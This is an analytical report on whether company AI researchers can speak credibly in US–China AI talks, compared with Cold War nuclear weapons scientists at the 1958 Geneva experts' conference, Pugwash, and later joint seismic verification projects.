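# Company AI researchers and government weapons scientists as participants in talks between rival powers

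## The claim, and what makes a speaker credible in talks between rivals

Rival governments that negotiate over a dangerous technology need people who understand it, either at the talks or available to advise. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, many of those people came from weapons laboratories, which design nuclear weapons for a state and may be run by civil servants or a contractor. The United States and China, which announced official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in May 2026, now have a similar need. The people who know most about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, work for competing companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

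Many writers on AI policy contrast nuclear knowledge, which states owned, with knowledge of frontier AI, which competing companies own. A government could send its nuclear experts to talks, tell them what to disclose and stand behind what they said. To use knowledge of frontier AI in talks, it must first get it from the companies. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), published on Kissinger's website, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that governments had led the development of nuclear technology, while company scientists were by then "far ahead of any analogous effort in government". They added that competing firms would give national interests too little weight. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls that a US law of 1946 placed technical information about atomic energy with a government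 commission. States decided how to govern the technology, and private parties had little chance to take part.

The contrast between company AI researchers and government weapons scientists is too simple. Contractors ran some of the nuclear work, some arms control involved companies with secrets to protect, and Chinese AI is neither fully corporate nor fully state-run. But the claim about who holds AI knowledge today is well supported.

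### Why companies hold the knowledge

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%), and universities built one on their own. The list is hand-picked and would not include a model that a government built in secret. Still, the inputs to frontier models also suggest that companies build most of them.

One is money. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier, 2026). Much of such spending buys computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Companies also use money to attract researchers. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, more than any ministry or university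 could match.

Companies also keep much of what they learn to themselves. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, and much of the know-how for building a frontier model fits that definition. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even basic facts about several of the largest systems, such as the size of the training data.

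Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the US–China talks, places AI expertise in small teams inside the leading companies. It also calls AI the first technology this important that no government developed or incubated. That is debatable, since Vermeer counts genetic engineering as another field that private actors lead. The point about small teams matters more for diplomacy, because if only a few dozen people at each company understand how its newest model behaves, a foreign ministry can't match their knowledge by hiring a few computer scientists.

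### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. In Track 1.5, some officials join private experts in an unofficial capacity, and in Track II, all the participants are private individuals. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that neither unofficial form carries the weight of a meeting between governments. Unofficial talks offer privacy and the chance to say things that an official cannot or will not say. Occasionally they become official. The talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and ended as Track I.

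Unofficial talks on AI between the two countries already exist. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites as an example the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which scientists have agreed on joint statements, including a list of "red lines" that AI should not cross. A scientist can sign such a statement without binding any government or company to it.

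People who attend unofficial meetings may also come to expect more from official talks than experienced negotiators do. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, advice for the 2026 talks by the former US diplomat Kimmel, reports a small poll on twelve possible topics. Seven former officials with experience of US–China negotiation rated only two of the topics as more likely than not to lead to progress. Six people from Track II and AI safety circles were more hopeful about nearly every topic. All thirteen were Kimmel's contacts or people they referred, so the poll is only weak evidence. It fits the common complaint that experts underestimate how often official talks fail for reasons unrelated to the topic.

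### Four tests of a speaker

Whether a person can speak credibly for a technology depends on several things. The four tests below were devised for this report and are not an established scheme from diplomacy or law.

- Does the speaker know? This means knowledge of the work itself, and not only of a briefing about it.
- May the speaker disclose? Secrecy law, an employment contract or an instruction from a superior can each forbid it.
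- Can the speaker commit anyone, or at least reach those who can? A promise is worth little if nobody with authority has to keep it.
- Does the other side believe the speaker? Listeners will ask who pays the speaker, who cleared the words and whether they can check them.

A speaker who has one of these qualities may lack another. People learn the details of a secret technology by working on it, and their employers require them to keep those details secret, so the people who know the most may be the least free to speak. An outsider with nothing to gain is easier to trust, but employers keep outsiders away from the most sensitive results. The officials who can commit a government usually had careers that left no time for running experiments.

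Asia Society describes part of this as an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the bodies best able to evaluate AI models lack political authority and those with authority lack the skill to evaluate them. The term covers the tests of knowledge and commitment but not those of disclosure and belief. An exchange can fail on either of the latter even when one person has both expertise and rank.

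No single speaker has to pass all four tests if a delegation can pool its members' strengths, with a diplomat making commitments and a scientist explaining the technology. A government would use a weapons scientist this way. Pooling is easy when everyone in the delegation has the same employer. With AI, the government first has to persuade a company to share what it knows, and then both have to agree on how much of it to tell a rival. Kimmel wants governments to draw on experts in companies, universities and safety organisations but keep the decisions for themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) instead calls for talks between government technical experts, which would require each government to employ enough of them.

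International law offers a partial remedy for the problem of commitment. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point to the Outer Space Treaty, under which states are responsible for what their commercial entities do in space. If a government accepted the same responsibility for its AI companies, its commitments would cover their conduct, but it would still lack their knowledge.

### One question, four answers

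A delegate from the rival power might ask how the other side tests whether its best model can help an attacker, and what those tests found. Even asking this is delicate, because Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system under test, and Asia Society warns that Washington can easily read such arguments as pressure for access to sensitive technology.

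The equivalent question for a weapons scientist would have been how they test whether a thief could set off one of their warheads, and what they found. A scientist who had worked on the warheads' locks could know the full answer. An American scientist speaking without official approval could have given almost none of it, because US law made information on weapons design secret from the moment it existed. But the government could release part of it. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without authorisation. On such a subject, the scientist could explain the method in terms that officials had cleared and decline to discuss the results. The listener would know that officials had approved the words, which makes them less candid but more binding.

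A company researcher who tested an AI model knows the method and the findings, but only for that company's models. The researcher can repeat whatever the employer has published, but unpublished findings may be trade secrets, and contracts and export law set further limits. The researcher cannot promise anything for the government or a competitor, and at most can take a request back to the company's management. Listeners may also doubt what the researcher says, because a company has reasons to make its product sound safe to customers and powerful to investors, and they cannot tell which motive shaped the answer. Chinese listeners may also worry about the company's ties to Washington. Asia Society observes that close cooperation between Washington and the leading companies can strengthen Beijing's belief that these firms are becoming part of the American security state.

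A company may not be free to share some findings about its own models. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. Someone at a weapons laboratory may therefore know things about a commercial AI model that many of its developers do not. This is one case where the contrast between state knowledge and company knowledge already does not hold.

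A professor could answer most freely. He or she could explain how to design such a test, describe experiments on models that anyone can use, and criticise what the companies have published. The delegate would probably find this answer the most believable of the four, since the professor has no model to sell. But the question was about the best model, which may not be on the market yet, and what its makers found. Stanford HAI warns that growing secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results, audit development and check safety claims. An honest professor would have to say "I don't know" when asked about the findings, and could not commit anyone to finding out.

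The diplomat can speak for the government, within instructions, and can agree to another meeting or an exchange of documents. An American diplomat would need a briefing on the substance, most likely from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has the most model-testing expertise in the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models under voluntary arrangements, but it has no power to stop a release.

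Passing on what CAISI found would be harder still. In June 2026 officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluation reports. An executive order that month set up a process for measuring models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark, because a published threshold could reveal something about the government's own cyber operations. So a well-briefed diplomat might know that a model had crossed the threshold but be unable to tell the rival what the threshold was. Much of the answer would then be a state secret, as it would have been for the weapons scientist, though the model would still belong to a company.

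### How scholars treat the contrast

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of the nuclear comparison. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. Her search terms paired "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case, but left out those that engaged too little with nuclear history or made no recommendation for AI.

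That left 43 works, which she sorted by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation at home. She also collected the differences that authors raise against the analogy. These include private industry's dominant role in AI, compared with early state control of nuclear technology, as well as the intangibility of software, the speed of progress, the difficulty of verification, and the lack of any agreement on AI's risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. Some authors cite the prominence of non-state developers as a reason to doubt that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would work for AI.

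Klyman and Piliero, whom Hatz cites among the critics of the analogy, give the point more weight. Their table comparing the two technologies lists private-sector leadership as a feature of AI alone, and they note that firms built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two. They conclude that private ownership makes advanced AI harder to control, because governments lack a monopoly on the chips, talent and know-how it requires. They still recommend dialogue with rivals and sharing safety technology, on the model of the coded locks.

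Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ greatly. She finds that authors use the nuclear case for at least three purposes that do not depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry precisely. It provides warnings about what failed, or about what worked then but would fail now. It also makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to raise, because statesmen once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body. Hatz considers it a result to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI.

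This is persuasive, but I have a reservation about the sample. Hatz selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so their authors could be expected to find it useful. She also searched only in English, which is a real gap when one of the two powers in question is China. None of her four problem areas concerns who should speak for the technology. The closest she comes is noting that some authors turn to nuclear experience with norms, transparency and expert communities where formal verification looks out of reach. She also summarises a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of US cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, in which the experts' governments already owned the secrets. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive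 information.

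## 1946 to 1963: nuclear scientists as state experts

The American government's control over what its nuclear scientists could say began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered making and using atomic weapons, producing the uranium and plutonium for them, and using those materials for power. Unlike most government secrets, Restricted Data was secret without an official having to classify it, no matter who produced it. It stayed secret until the commission found that publishing it would not harm national defence. Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

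A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, opened civilian nuclear power to private companies but kept the category of Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Commission alone decided whether to declassify most of this data, but it needed the Department of Defense's agreement for data that mainly concerned the military use of weapons. The president settled any dispute between them. The scientist who had made a discovery had no vote in these decisions. Congress amended the act in 1958 so that the government could share more weapons information with nuclear allies, chiefly Britain, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* (1996). Courts have not settled whether the law could bind a private citizen who worked out a weapon design without government help, because the government dropped its case against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 before an appeals court ruled.

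The Soviet Union relied more on isolation. Its first weapons laboratory, the design bureau KB-11, occupied the monastery town of Sarov, which the authorities fenced off, removed from maps and code-named Arzamas-16. Yulii Khariton, who had earned his doctorate at Cambridge in the 1920s, directed its scientific work from 1946. Once he was building bombs, the state cut him off from foreign scientists and kept his job secret for decades. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, worked at KB-11 from 1950 to 1968. The Soviet scientists foreigners met usually came from the Academy of Sciences, which ran the country's leading research institutes. Some of them had done weapons work, and foreigners could not always tell which ones.

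### Contractors in the weapons programme

Few American weapons scientists were civil servants. The University of California ran Los Alamos, which designed the first bombs, and from 1952 it also ran a second design laboratory at Livermore. From 1949 the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of warheads. Union Carbide operated the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, handed them over to General Electric in 1946, and later built and ran the Savannah River plant.

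The government owned the plants, the materials and the designs, even though private employers held the knowledge, as they do in AI today. The 1946 act ruled out patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, and no contractor had a rival warhead to sell. Los Alamos and Livermore competed, sometimes bitterly, to design the next weapon, but they had a single customer and the same university managed both. Profits were small or nil. DuPont took a fee of one dollar for Hanford, and AT&T ran Sandia without profit. Some contractors had related commercial interests, notably General Electric, which began selling civilian power reactors in the 1950s, but none could choose to publish a weapon design or withhold one from the government. Negotiators had to protect companies' trade secrets only in later treaties, above all the one on chemical weapons.

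### The Geneva Conference of Experts

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. The historian of science Barth explains in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) that President Eisenhower refused to hold political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he gave way in May. Jacobson and Stein give the fullest account in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966). They used the conference records and interviewed most of the American scientists involved and some British and United Nations officials, so they know much more about American motives than Soviet ones.

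James Fisk chaired the Western panel. He was a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, and had spent most of his career there, apart from some teaching and a period in 1947 and 1948 as the Atomic Energy Commission's director of research. Although he was a company executive, he came as a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, and the secrets involved belonged to the government. The other two Americans on the panel were Robert Bacher, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, and Ernest Lawrence, who directed the University of California Radiation Laboratory, including Livermore. Britain sent John Cockcroft and William Penney, the head of its weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, France sent Yves Rocard, and Canada sent Ormond Solandt. The advisers included two senior weapons scientists, Harold Brown of Livermore and J. Carson Mark of Los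 Alamos, along with Hans Bethe of Cornell University and several of the people who ran the American system for detecting foreign tests.

The US government balanced its team by opinion as well as by field. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had wanted Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a test ban, but proposed Lawrence after meeting strong resistance. Bacher mildly favoured a ban, and Fisk was considered neutral. During the conference, Lawrence fell seriously ill, and the Livermore advisers stayed in touch with Teller by cable and telephone.

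The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, was a geophysicist and Communist Party member who directed one of the Academy's institutes. His delegation included Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate; Igor Tamm, who had worked with Sakharov on the hydrogen bomb; the seismologist Mikhail Sadovsky; and three other specialists. The eighth member, Semen Tsarapkin, was a diplomat who headed the foreign ministry's section for international organisations and had years of experience in Washington and at the United Nations. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he did much to decide the Soviet position. The Americans had brought three fairly junior State Department officers as advisers, including a 33-year-old in charge of disarmament.

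This difference in rank followed from the instructions. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that the Americans should treat their task as "a purely scientific technical job" and that he foresaw no need for political guidance. In a private meeting with Fisk, however, he said that the monitoring system need not be perfect, provided it made cheating too risky for the Soviet Union, according to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. Another State Department memorandum describes a plan for the United States to choose the allied members, who would serve as individual experts and not as government representatives. The Americans had one firm political order, which was that any system must eventually cover mainland China. Since Washington did not recognise the government there, they had to ask for a "worldwide" system without naming the country. Nobody told them how small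 an explosion the system had to detect, although this would largely determine how many monitoring posts the Soviet Union would have to accept.

The Soviet delegation's instructions have to be inferred from its behavior. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* gives the best view of this. He sat with the American advisers as a consultant to the president's science committee, but he was also the CIA's head of scientific intelligence and wrote his account for colleagues there. He says the Soviet delegation kept stopping to hear from Moscow. On the eve of the conference it was unclear whether the Soviets would come, and Eisenhower (1958) told Fisk's group in *Telegram to the Delegates to the Geneva Technical Conference* that they were leaving "under uncertain conditions". The Soviets came, but spent two days trying to get the West to promise that tests would stop if the conference succeeded.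 When Fisk refused, they asked for a day's delay and dropped the demand. Technical work began on 4 July.

Fisk could not release data on his own authority either. He had asked in advance for certain facts about test detection, and the commission authorized John Morse, a navy captain travelling with the delegation, to declassify a fixed list of topics. Anything else had to be referred to Washington. A week into the conference, the Pentagon's liaison committee opposed releasing anything more, because the Soviets had so far offered theories and few facts.

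### From 650 posts to 170

The experts first discussed how to detect an explosion from sound waves in air and water, radio signals, radioactive debris and seismic waves. The Soviets generally argued that detection was easy and the Americans that it was hard, which suited their governments, since Moscow wanted few foreigners on its soil and Washington wanted strict controls. Evidence sometimes changed the experts' minds. When the Soviets presented optimistic theoretical ranges for sound waves, three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations and showed that the real ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text almost unchanged.

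Agreement on collecting debris took longer because the West wanted to use aircraft and the Soviets suspected spying. After several weeks they agreed that a country's own aircraft would make occasional flights over its territory with foreign observers aboard. The Western scientists sent only this text to Washington for approval.

Underground explosions were the hardest problem, because only seismic waves reveal them at a distance and earthquakes make seismic waves too. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so every station records a push first. An earthquake usually pulls the ground inward in some directions. To tell one from the other, several stations must record the first movement clearly, and the Western scientists insisted on five. All their estimates rested on one American underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion of 19 September 1957 (a kiloton is the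 energy of 1,000 tons of TNT).

The two sides then put forward plans for a network of control posts. Jacobson and Stein record three of them.

| Plan | Control posts | Estimated performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorov's proposal | 100 to 110 | By a Western estimate, would identify 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons |
| Calculation by Harold Brown and Richard Latter | About 650 | Would identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
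| Penney's compromise | About 170 on land, plus several ships | Would recognise as natural about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as strong as 1 kiloton |

Brown was 29 and Latter, of the RAND Corporation, was 35. Fedorov made clear that Moscow would not accept their network. On 5 August Penney presented the compromise, which kept the one-kiloton standard for the atmosphere and the oceans but in effect relaxed it to five kilotons underground. Fisk suggested a report that set out all three plans and left the choice to governments, but Fedorov would sign only a report with a single plan. Fisk then pressed Washington to say whether Penney's plan carried an acceptable risk for the United States, but got no answer. On 11 August the scientists agreed on Penney's plan anyway.

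Their final report, adopted on 21 August, called for 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about 30 specialists, and about 10 on ships. It estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year of five-kiloton strength would still look like possible explosions, and it allowed an international body to send inspectors to those sites. Scoville regarded the overflights, the 15 to 20 posts he expected on Soviet soil, and the principle of inspection as major Soviet concessions.

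Fisk would not go beyond this. The State Department's *Telegram Denuc 163 From Geneva* reports that Fedorov pressed him in mid-August to accept "parity" between the blocs in the body that would run the system, and that Fisk refused to discuss it under any circumstances. Fisk called the result a common understanding of technical problems. But choosing a threshold meant choosing how much cheating to risk, which Jacobson and Stein rightly call a political judgement. Many of the Western scientists seem to have realised only towards the end that diplomats would build on their work. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban on the basis of the report, and talks opened on 31 October.

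### How new American data reopened the findings

On 30 October, the day before the talks opened, the United States finished another test series in Nevada, Hardtack II. It included seven underground explosions by Barth's count and eight by Jacobson and Stein's. American seismologists learned from two of the larger ones, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, that they had overestimated the Rainier signal, and they lowered its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Weaker earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this small change meant that many more earthquakes would resemble a nuclear test. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiators told the Geneva talks that the number of unidentified earthquakes at the five-kiloton level would be at least ten times the experts' estimate. According to the State Department's summary, the level at which the network could reliably detect underground tests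 had risen from 5 kilotons to 20.

Dulles and Eisenhower, not the seismologists, decided whether to disclose the new data. Dulles would have preferred to withhold it and have any breakdown blamed on Soviet objections to inspection. Eisenhower thought his government could not and should not hide scientific facts.

A theoretical result further damaged the case for the network. At Teller's request, scientists at Livermore and RAND looked for ways to evade it. Albert Latter, whose brother had gone to Geneva, calculated that setting off an explosion in a large enough underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Bethe, who had told the 1958 conference that such muffling would not work, accepted the calculation. The government kept it secret for most of 1959, so Americans who doubted the network had to argue in public from the Nevada data, although the cavities worried them more.

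Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider any of this. In November and December 1959 Fisk and Fedorov met again in Geneva, with many of the same colleagues, and this time the scientists split along national lines. Barth reconstructs one dispute that shows how the split worked. The two sides fitted different formulas to the same explosions, with *M* for seismic magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons:

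- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two differ by only about a tenth of a magnitude at 20 kilotons, but by more than half a magnitude at one kiloton, where log *Y* is zero. The Americans concluded that about 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets, who had left out readings they considered unreliable, put the number at 3,000. The 1958 experts had said 10,000. No Soviet scientist defended the standard American seismograph, and no American criticised it. Fedorov asked whether Latter, an open opponent of a ban, had come "to help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that".

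Government scientists did not always argue what their governments wanted. Bethe supported a ban and still defended the cavity theory in front of the Soviets. Later evidence did not favour only one side, and Soviet optimism about detection turned out to be partly right, though the Soviets had not proved it. By 1962 American research had lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from about 600 a year to 170. Jacobson and Stein judge that detection then looked somewhat easier than most American scientists had believed even in 1958.

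### Who went to Pugwash in 1957

A year before the Geneva conference, a different group of scientists met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The philosopher Bertrand Russell convened them after he and Albert Einstein had appealed to scientists to consider the dangers of nuclear war, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Pugwash (1958) lists 22 attendees: seven from the United States, three each from Japan and the Soviet Union, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Fourteen were physicists, and the rest worked in chemistry, biophysics, genetics, medicine, psychiatry and law.

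None of the 22 is known to have been designing nuclear weapons at the time. The list gives their fields but not their employers, so this is based on their biographies, which are less complete for the Soviet guests. At least five had worked on the wartime bomb project: Victor Weisskopf, Leo Szilard, Eugene Rabinowitch, Mark Oliphant and Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos before the end of the war. Nearly all the others held posts in universities or research institutes. The John S. Foster on the list was a Canadian physicist, not his son of the same name, who designed weapons at Livermore and later became its director.

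The Soviet guests had closer ties to the state. Aleksandr Topchiev was an organic chemist and, according to Anne Eaton, who was at the meeting, also secretary general of the Academy of Sciences. Dmitri Skobeltsyn directed the physics institute where Tamm and Sakharov had begun their hydrogen bomb work. Some accounts count four Soviet participants instead of three. Scientific Russia names the fourth as Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official of the Academy's presidium.

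### The four tests applied to both groups

The Geneva experts knew more about detecting nuclear tests than the Pugwash physicists did. They included the people who ran detection networks and measured explosions, though they had only one underground test to work from. The Pugwash physicists had no access to current bomb designs, but they could still find out a good deal. In 1955 Rotblat had worked out from published fallout data that the bomb the United States tested at Bikini the year before got much of its energy from splitting uranium. But nobody at Pugwash could have said how well the American detection system worked.

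At Geneva, both delegations kept the performance of their national systems secret, and the Western scientists used figures that were already largely public. The Pugwash group had less to hide, and no official cleared what its Western members said. But the rules on Restricted Data still bound the Americans who had worked on the bomb, and the Soviet scientists could attend only with their government's permission.

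Neither group could commit a government, but the official experts had clearly closer links to theirs. According to Scientific Russia, people came to Pugwash by personal invitation and never claimed to represent a country. The 1957 statement, preserved as Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting* (1957), carries 20 of the 22 names, omitting Szilard's and Foster's. Fisk had no power to bind the United States, but he reported to his government every day, and within 24 hours of the final session the president had adopted his report as a basis for negotiation. The Soviet panel had an even more direct link to its government through Tsarapkin, who later led the Soviet side in the diplomatic talks.

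The other side believed the scientists on some subjects but not on others. Late in the conference Fedorov announced that Soviet instruments had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer, when Washington had admitted to only 14. The Americans knew they had planned 32 but that two had failed, so they concluded that the Soviets had got the number some other way, perhaps by listening to American radio traffic. Yet Scoville reports that the conference also increased trust. Many on the American team had expected the Soviets to seek a system they could cheat. The Soviets instead pushed for one sensitive enough to catch one-kiloton tests, and every Western delegate Scoville discussed this with changed his mind. He predicted that the Soviets would openly abandon a test moratorium before they risked being caught in a secret test. They did openly abandon one in August 1961, though Bethe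 thought that their weapons laboratories had been preparing throughout.

Scientists at Pugwash did not have to defend a delegation's position and could concede a point without losing a negotiation. That may have made the Western academics easier to believe, but it did less for the credibility of Topchiev, who helped run a Soviet state institution.

The government experts and the Pugwash participants also overlapped more and more. Fedorov went to the third Pugwash conference in September 1958, a few weeks after signing the Geneva report. Semenov, Tamm and Sadovsky attended the 1960 conference in Moscow. So did Jerome Wiesner, who within two months was President Kennedy's science adviser and sat on the committee that shaped American test ban policy.

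### What the experts contributed to the 1963 treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, and Barth attributes this to the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree in 1959 on how to detect small underground tests. The treaty included no inspectors and none of the 170 posts that had been the basis of negotiation for three years, because American officials believed they could detect most of the banned tests from outside Soviet territory.

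The experts helped start formal negotiations by agreeing in 1958, then helped narrow what those negotiations could achieve by disagreeing in 1959. Jacobson and Stein do not support a larger claim about their influence on the treaty. Senator Albert Gore had already proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1958, and Jacobson and Stein list several reasons for the 1962 change in American policy that had little to do with Geneva: fallout was approaching its highest levels, many governments objected to new atmospheric tests, and the Kennedy administration had begun to think it had enough nuclear weapons. Seismology was by then making a complete ban look easier to police, and Washington offered both a complete and a partial ban that August. By early 1963 the two governments were arguing over how many inspections to allow each year, which a formula for seismic magnitude could not settle. Moscow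 offered two or three, and Washington wanted seven.

There is less evidence that Pugwash shaped the treaty. Scientific Russia says the movement contributed to many Cold War arms agreements, but the attendance lists show only that some future advisers had met their Soviet counterparts. Sakharov, who could not attend either kind of meeting, wrote in his memoirs that in 1962 he urged the minister in charge of the Soviet weapons programme to propose a partial test ban. It is not known how much this influenced Khrushchev. American and Soviet weapons scientists first measured each other's underground explosions together in 1988.

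## 1986 to 1999: weapons laboratories working with each other directly

Two years before the weapons scientists measured each other's explosions, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American group that campaigned mainly on the environment and arms control, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. In May 1986 one of its physicists, Thomas Cochran, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around the test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada to show that instruments inside a country could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had suspended its own tests the previous summer and wanted the United States to follow. The Reagan administration opposed a ban.

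Cochran (1987) describes how quickly the two sides moved in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*. Within a week, the Academy's vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, had his government's approval in principle. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence for the equipment in just over a week. University seismologists from California and Nevada opened the first station with their Soviet colleagues on 9 July. By the end of August there were three stations, each within about 200 kilometres of the Kazakh test site.

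### What the seismic stations measured

The stations recorded background noise in the ground, which limits how small an explosion they can detect. They also recorded earthquakes, industrial blasts and American nuclear tests in Nevada, which showed how much seismic waves weaken as they travel through the earth.

This weakening mattered because since 1981 the US government had repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. But hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of a wave's energy than the cooler rock under Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from a distance than an American one of the same size. American officials corrected for only about half of the difference that the data suggested. Recording Nevada tests in Kazakhstan could help determine the right correction, since a wave loses the same energy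 in either direction. Cochran said the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance. He campaigned for a test ban, but other seismologists had already reached the same view.

In September 1987 the Soviets set off three chemical explosions near the test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. They were meant to imitate the signal of a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled in a cavern, the method of evasion that had worried American officials in 1959. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987), the stations picked up strong signals from all three. Charles Archambeau, who led the project's seismic research, concluded that instruments more than 1,000 kilometres away could detect such a test. Waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand happened to arrive a minute before those from one of the blasts, and the seismologists could easily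 tell them apart. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had had such data before, though three blasts in one region could not prove that a whole network would work.

The research was about rock, so neither party needed to know how a bomb worked. The two sides had agreed in writing that they did not need to record weapon tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the NRDC switch off the stations around each test. A military officer flew in to seal the instruments and returned afterwards to let the scientists restart them. At first, delays in getting the team back to the sites kept the stations out of action about half the time. The shutdowns also gave a private American group advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced.

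Only the American side of the project was private. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved the work on the day the first station opened, in its resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). It accepted a memo from a group that included the foreign minister, the defence minister and the minister in charge of nuclear weapons. It also told the party's propaganda department to arrange an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and television coverage featuring the American scientists.

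The US government could not easily stop private citizens from working in Kazakhstan, but it could keep their Soviet partners out of Nevada. It limited the Soviet seismologists to seven days in the country and barred them from the station sites unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The Soviet government refused to let them attend, so they worked from California, using slides, maps and rock samples to help choose the Nevada sites. In February 1987 Velikhov invited experts from Los Alamos and Livermore to a workshop in Moscow on measuring explosions, but they did not come.

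### The Joint Verification Experiment

The weapons laboratories became involved once both governments wanted them to. Their specialists went to Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats who were stuck on how to verify the 1974 treaty, which the US Senate had never approved. The two sides then tried out their methods on real explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, measuring an American test in Nevada, named Kearsarge, on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

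The American method, CORRTEX, measured yield at the site of the explosion. Technicians drilled a second hole about ten metres from the one that held the nuclear device and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable, shortening it. A recorder tracked the cable's length over a few thousandths of a second, which gave the speed of the shock wave, and a formula based on earlier tests converted that speed into a yield. The visitors needed a good deal of help from the host. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the explosion would shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. The visitors also had to know the properties of the rock, the position of the device in its canister and the materials packed around it.

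Seismologists could measure the same explosion from thousands of kilometres away. They averaged the magnitudes recorded at many stations, then converted the average into a yield using the kind of formula the two sides had disputed in 1959, with a correction for the test site.

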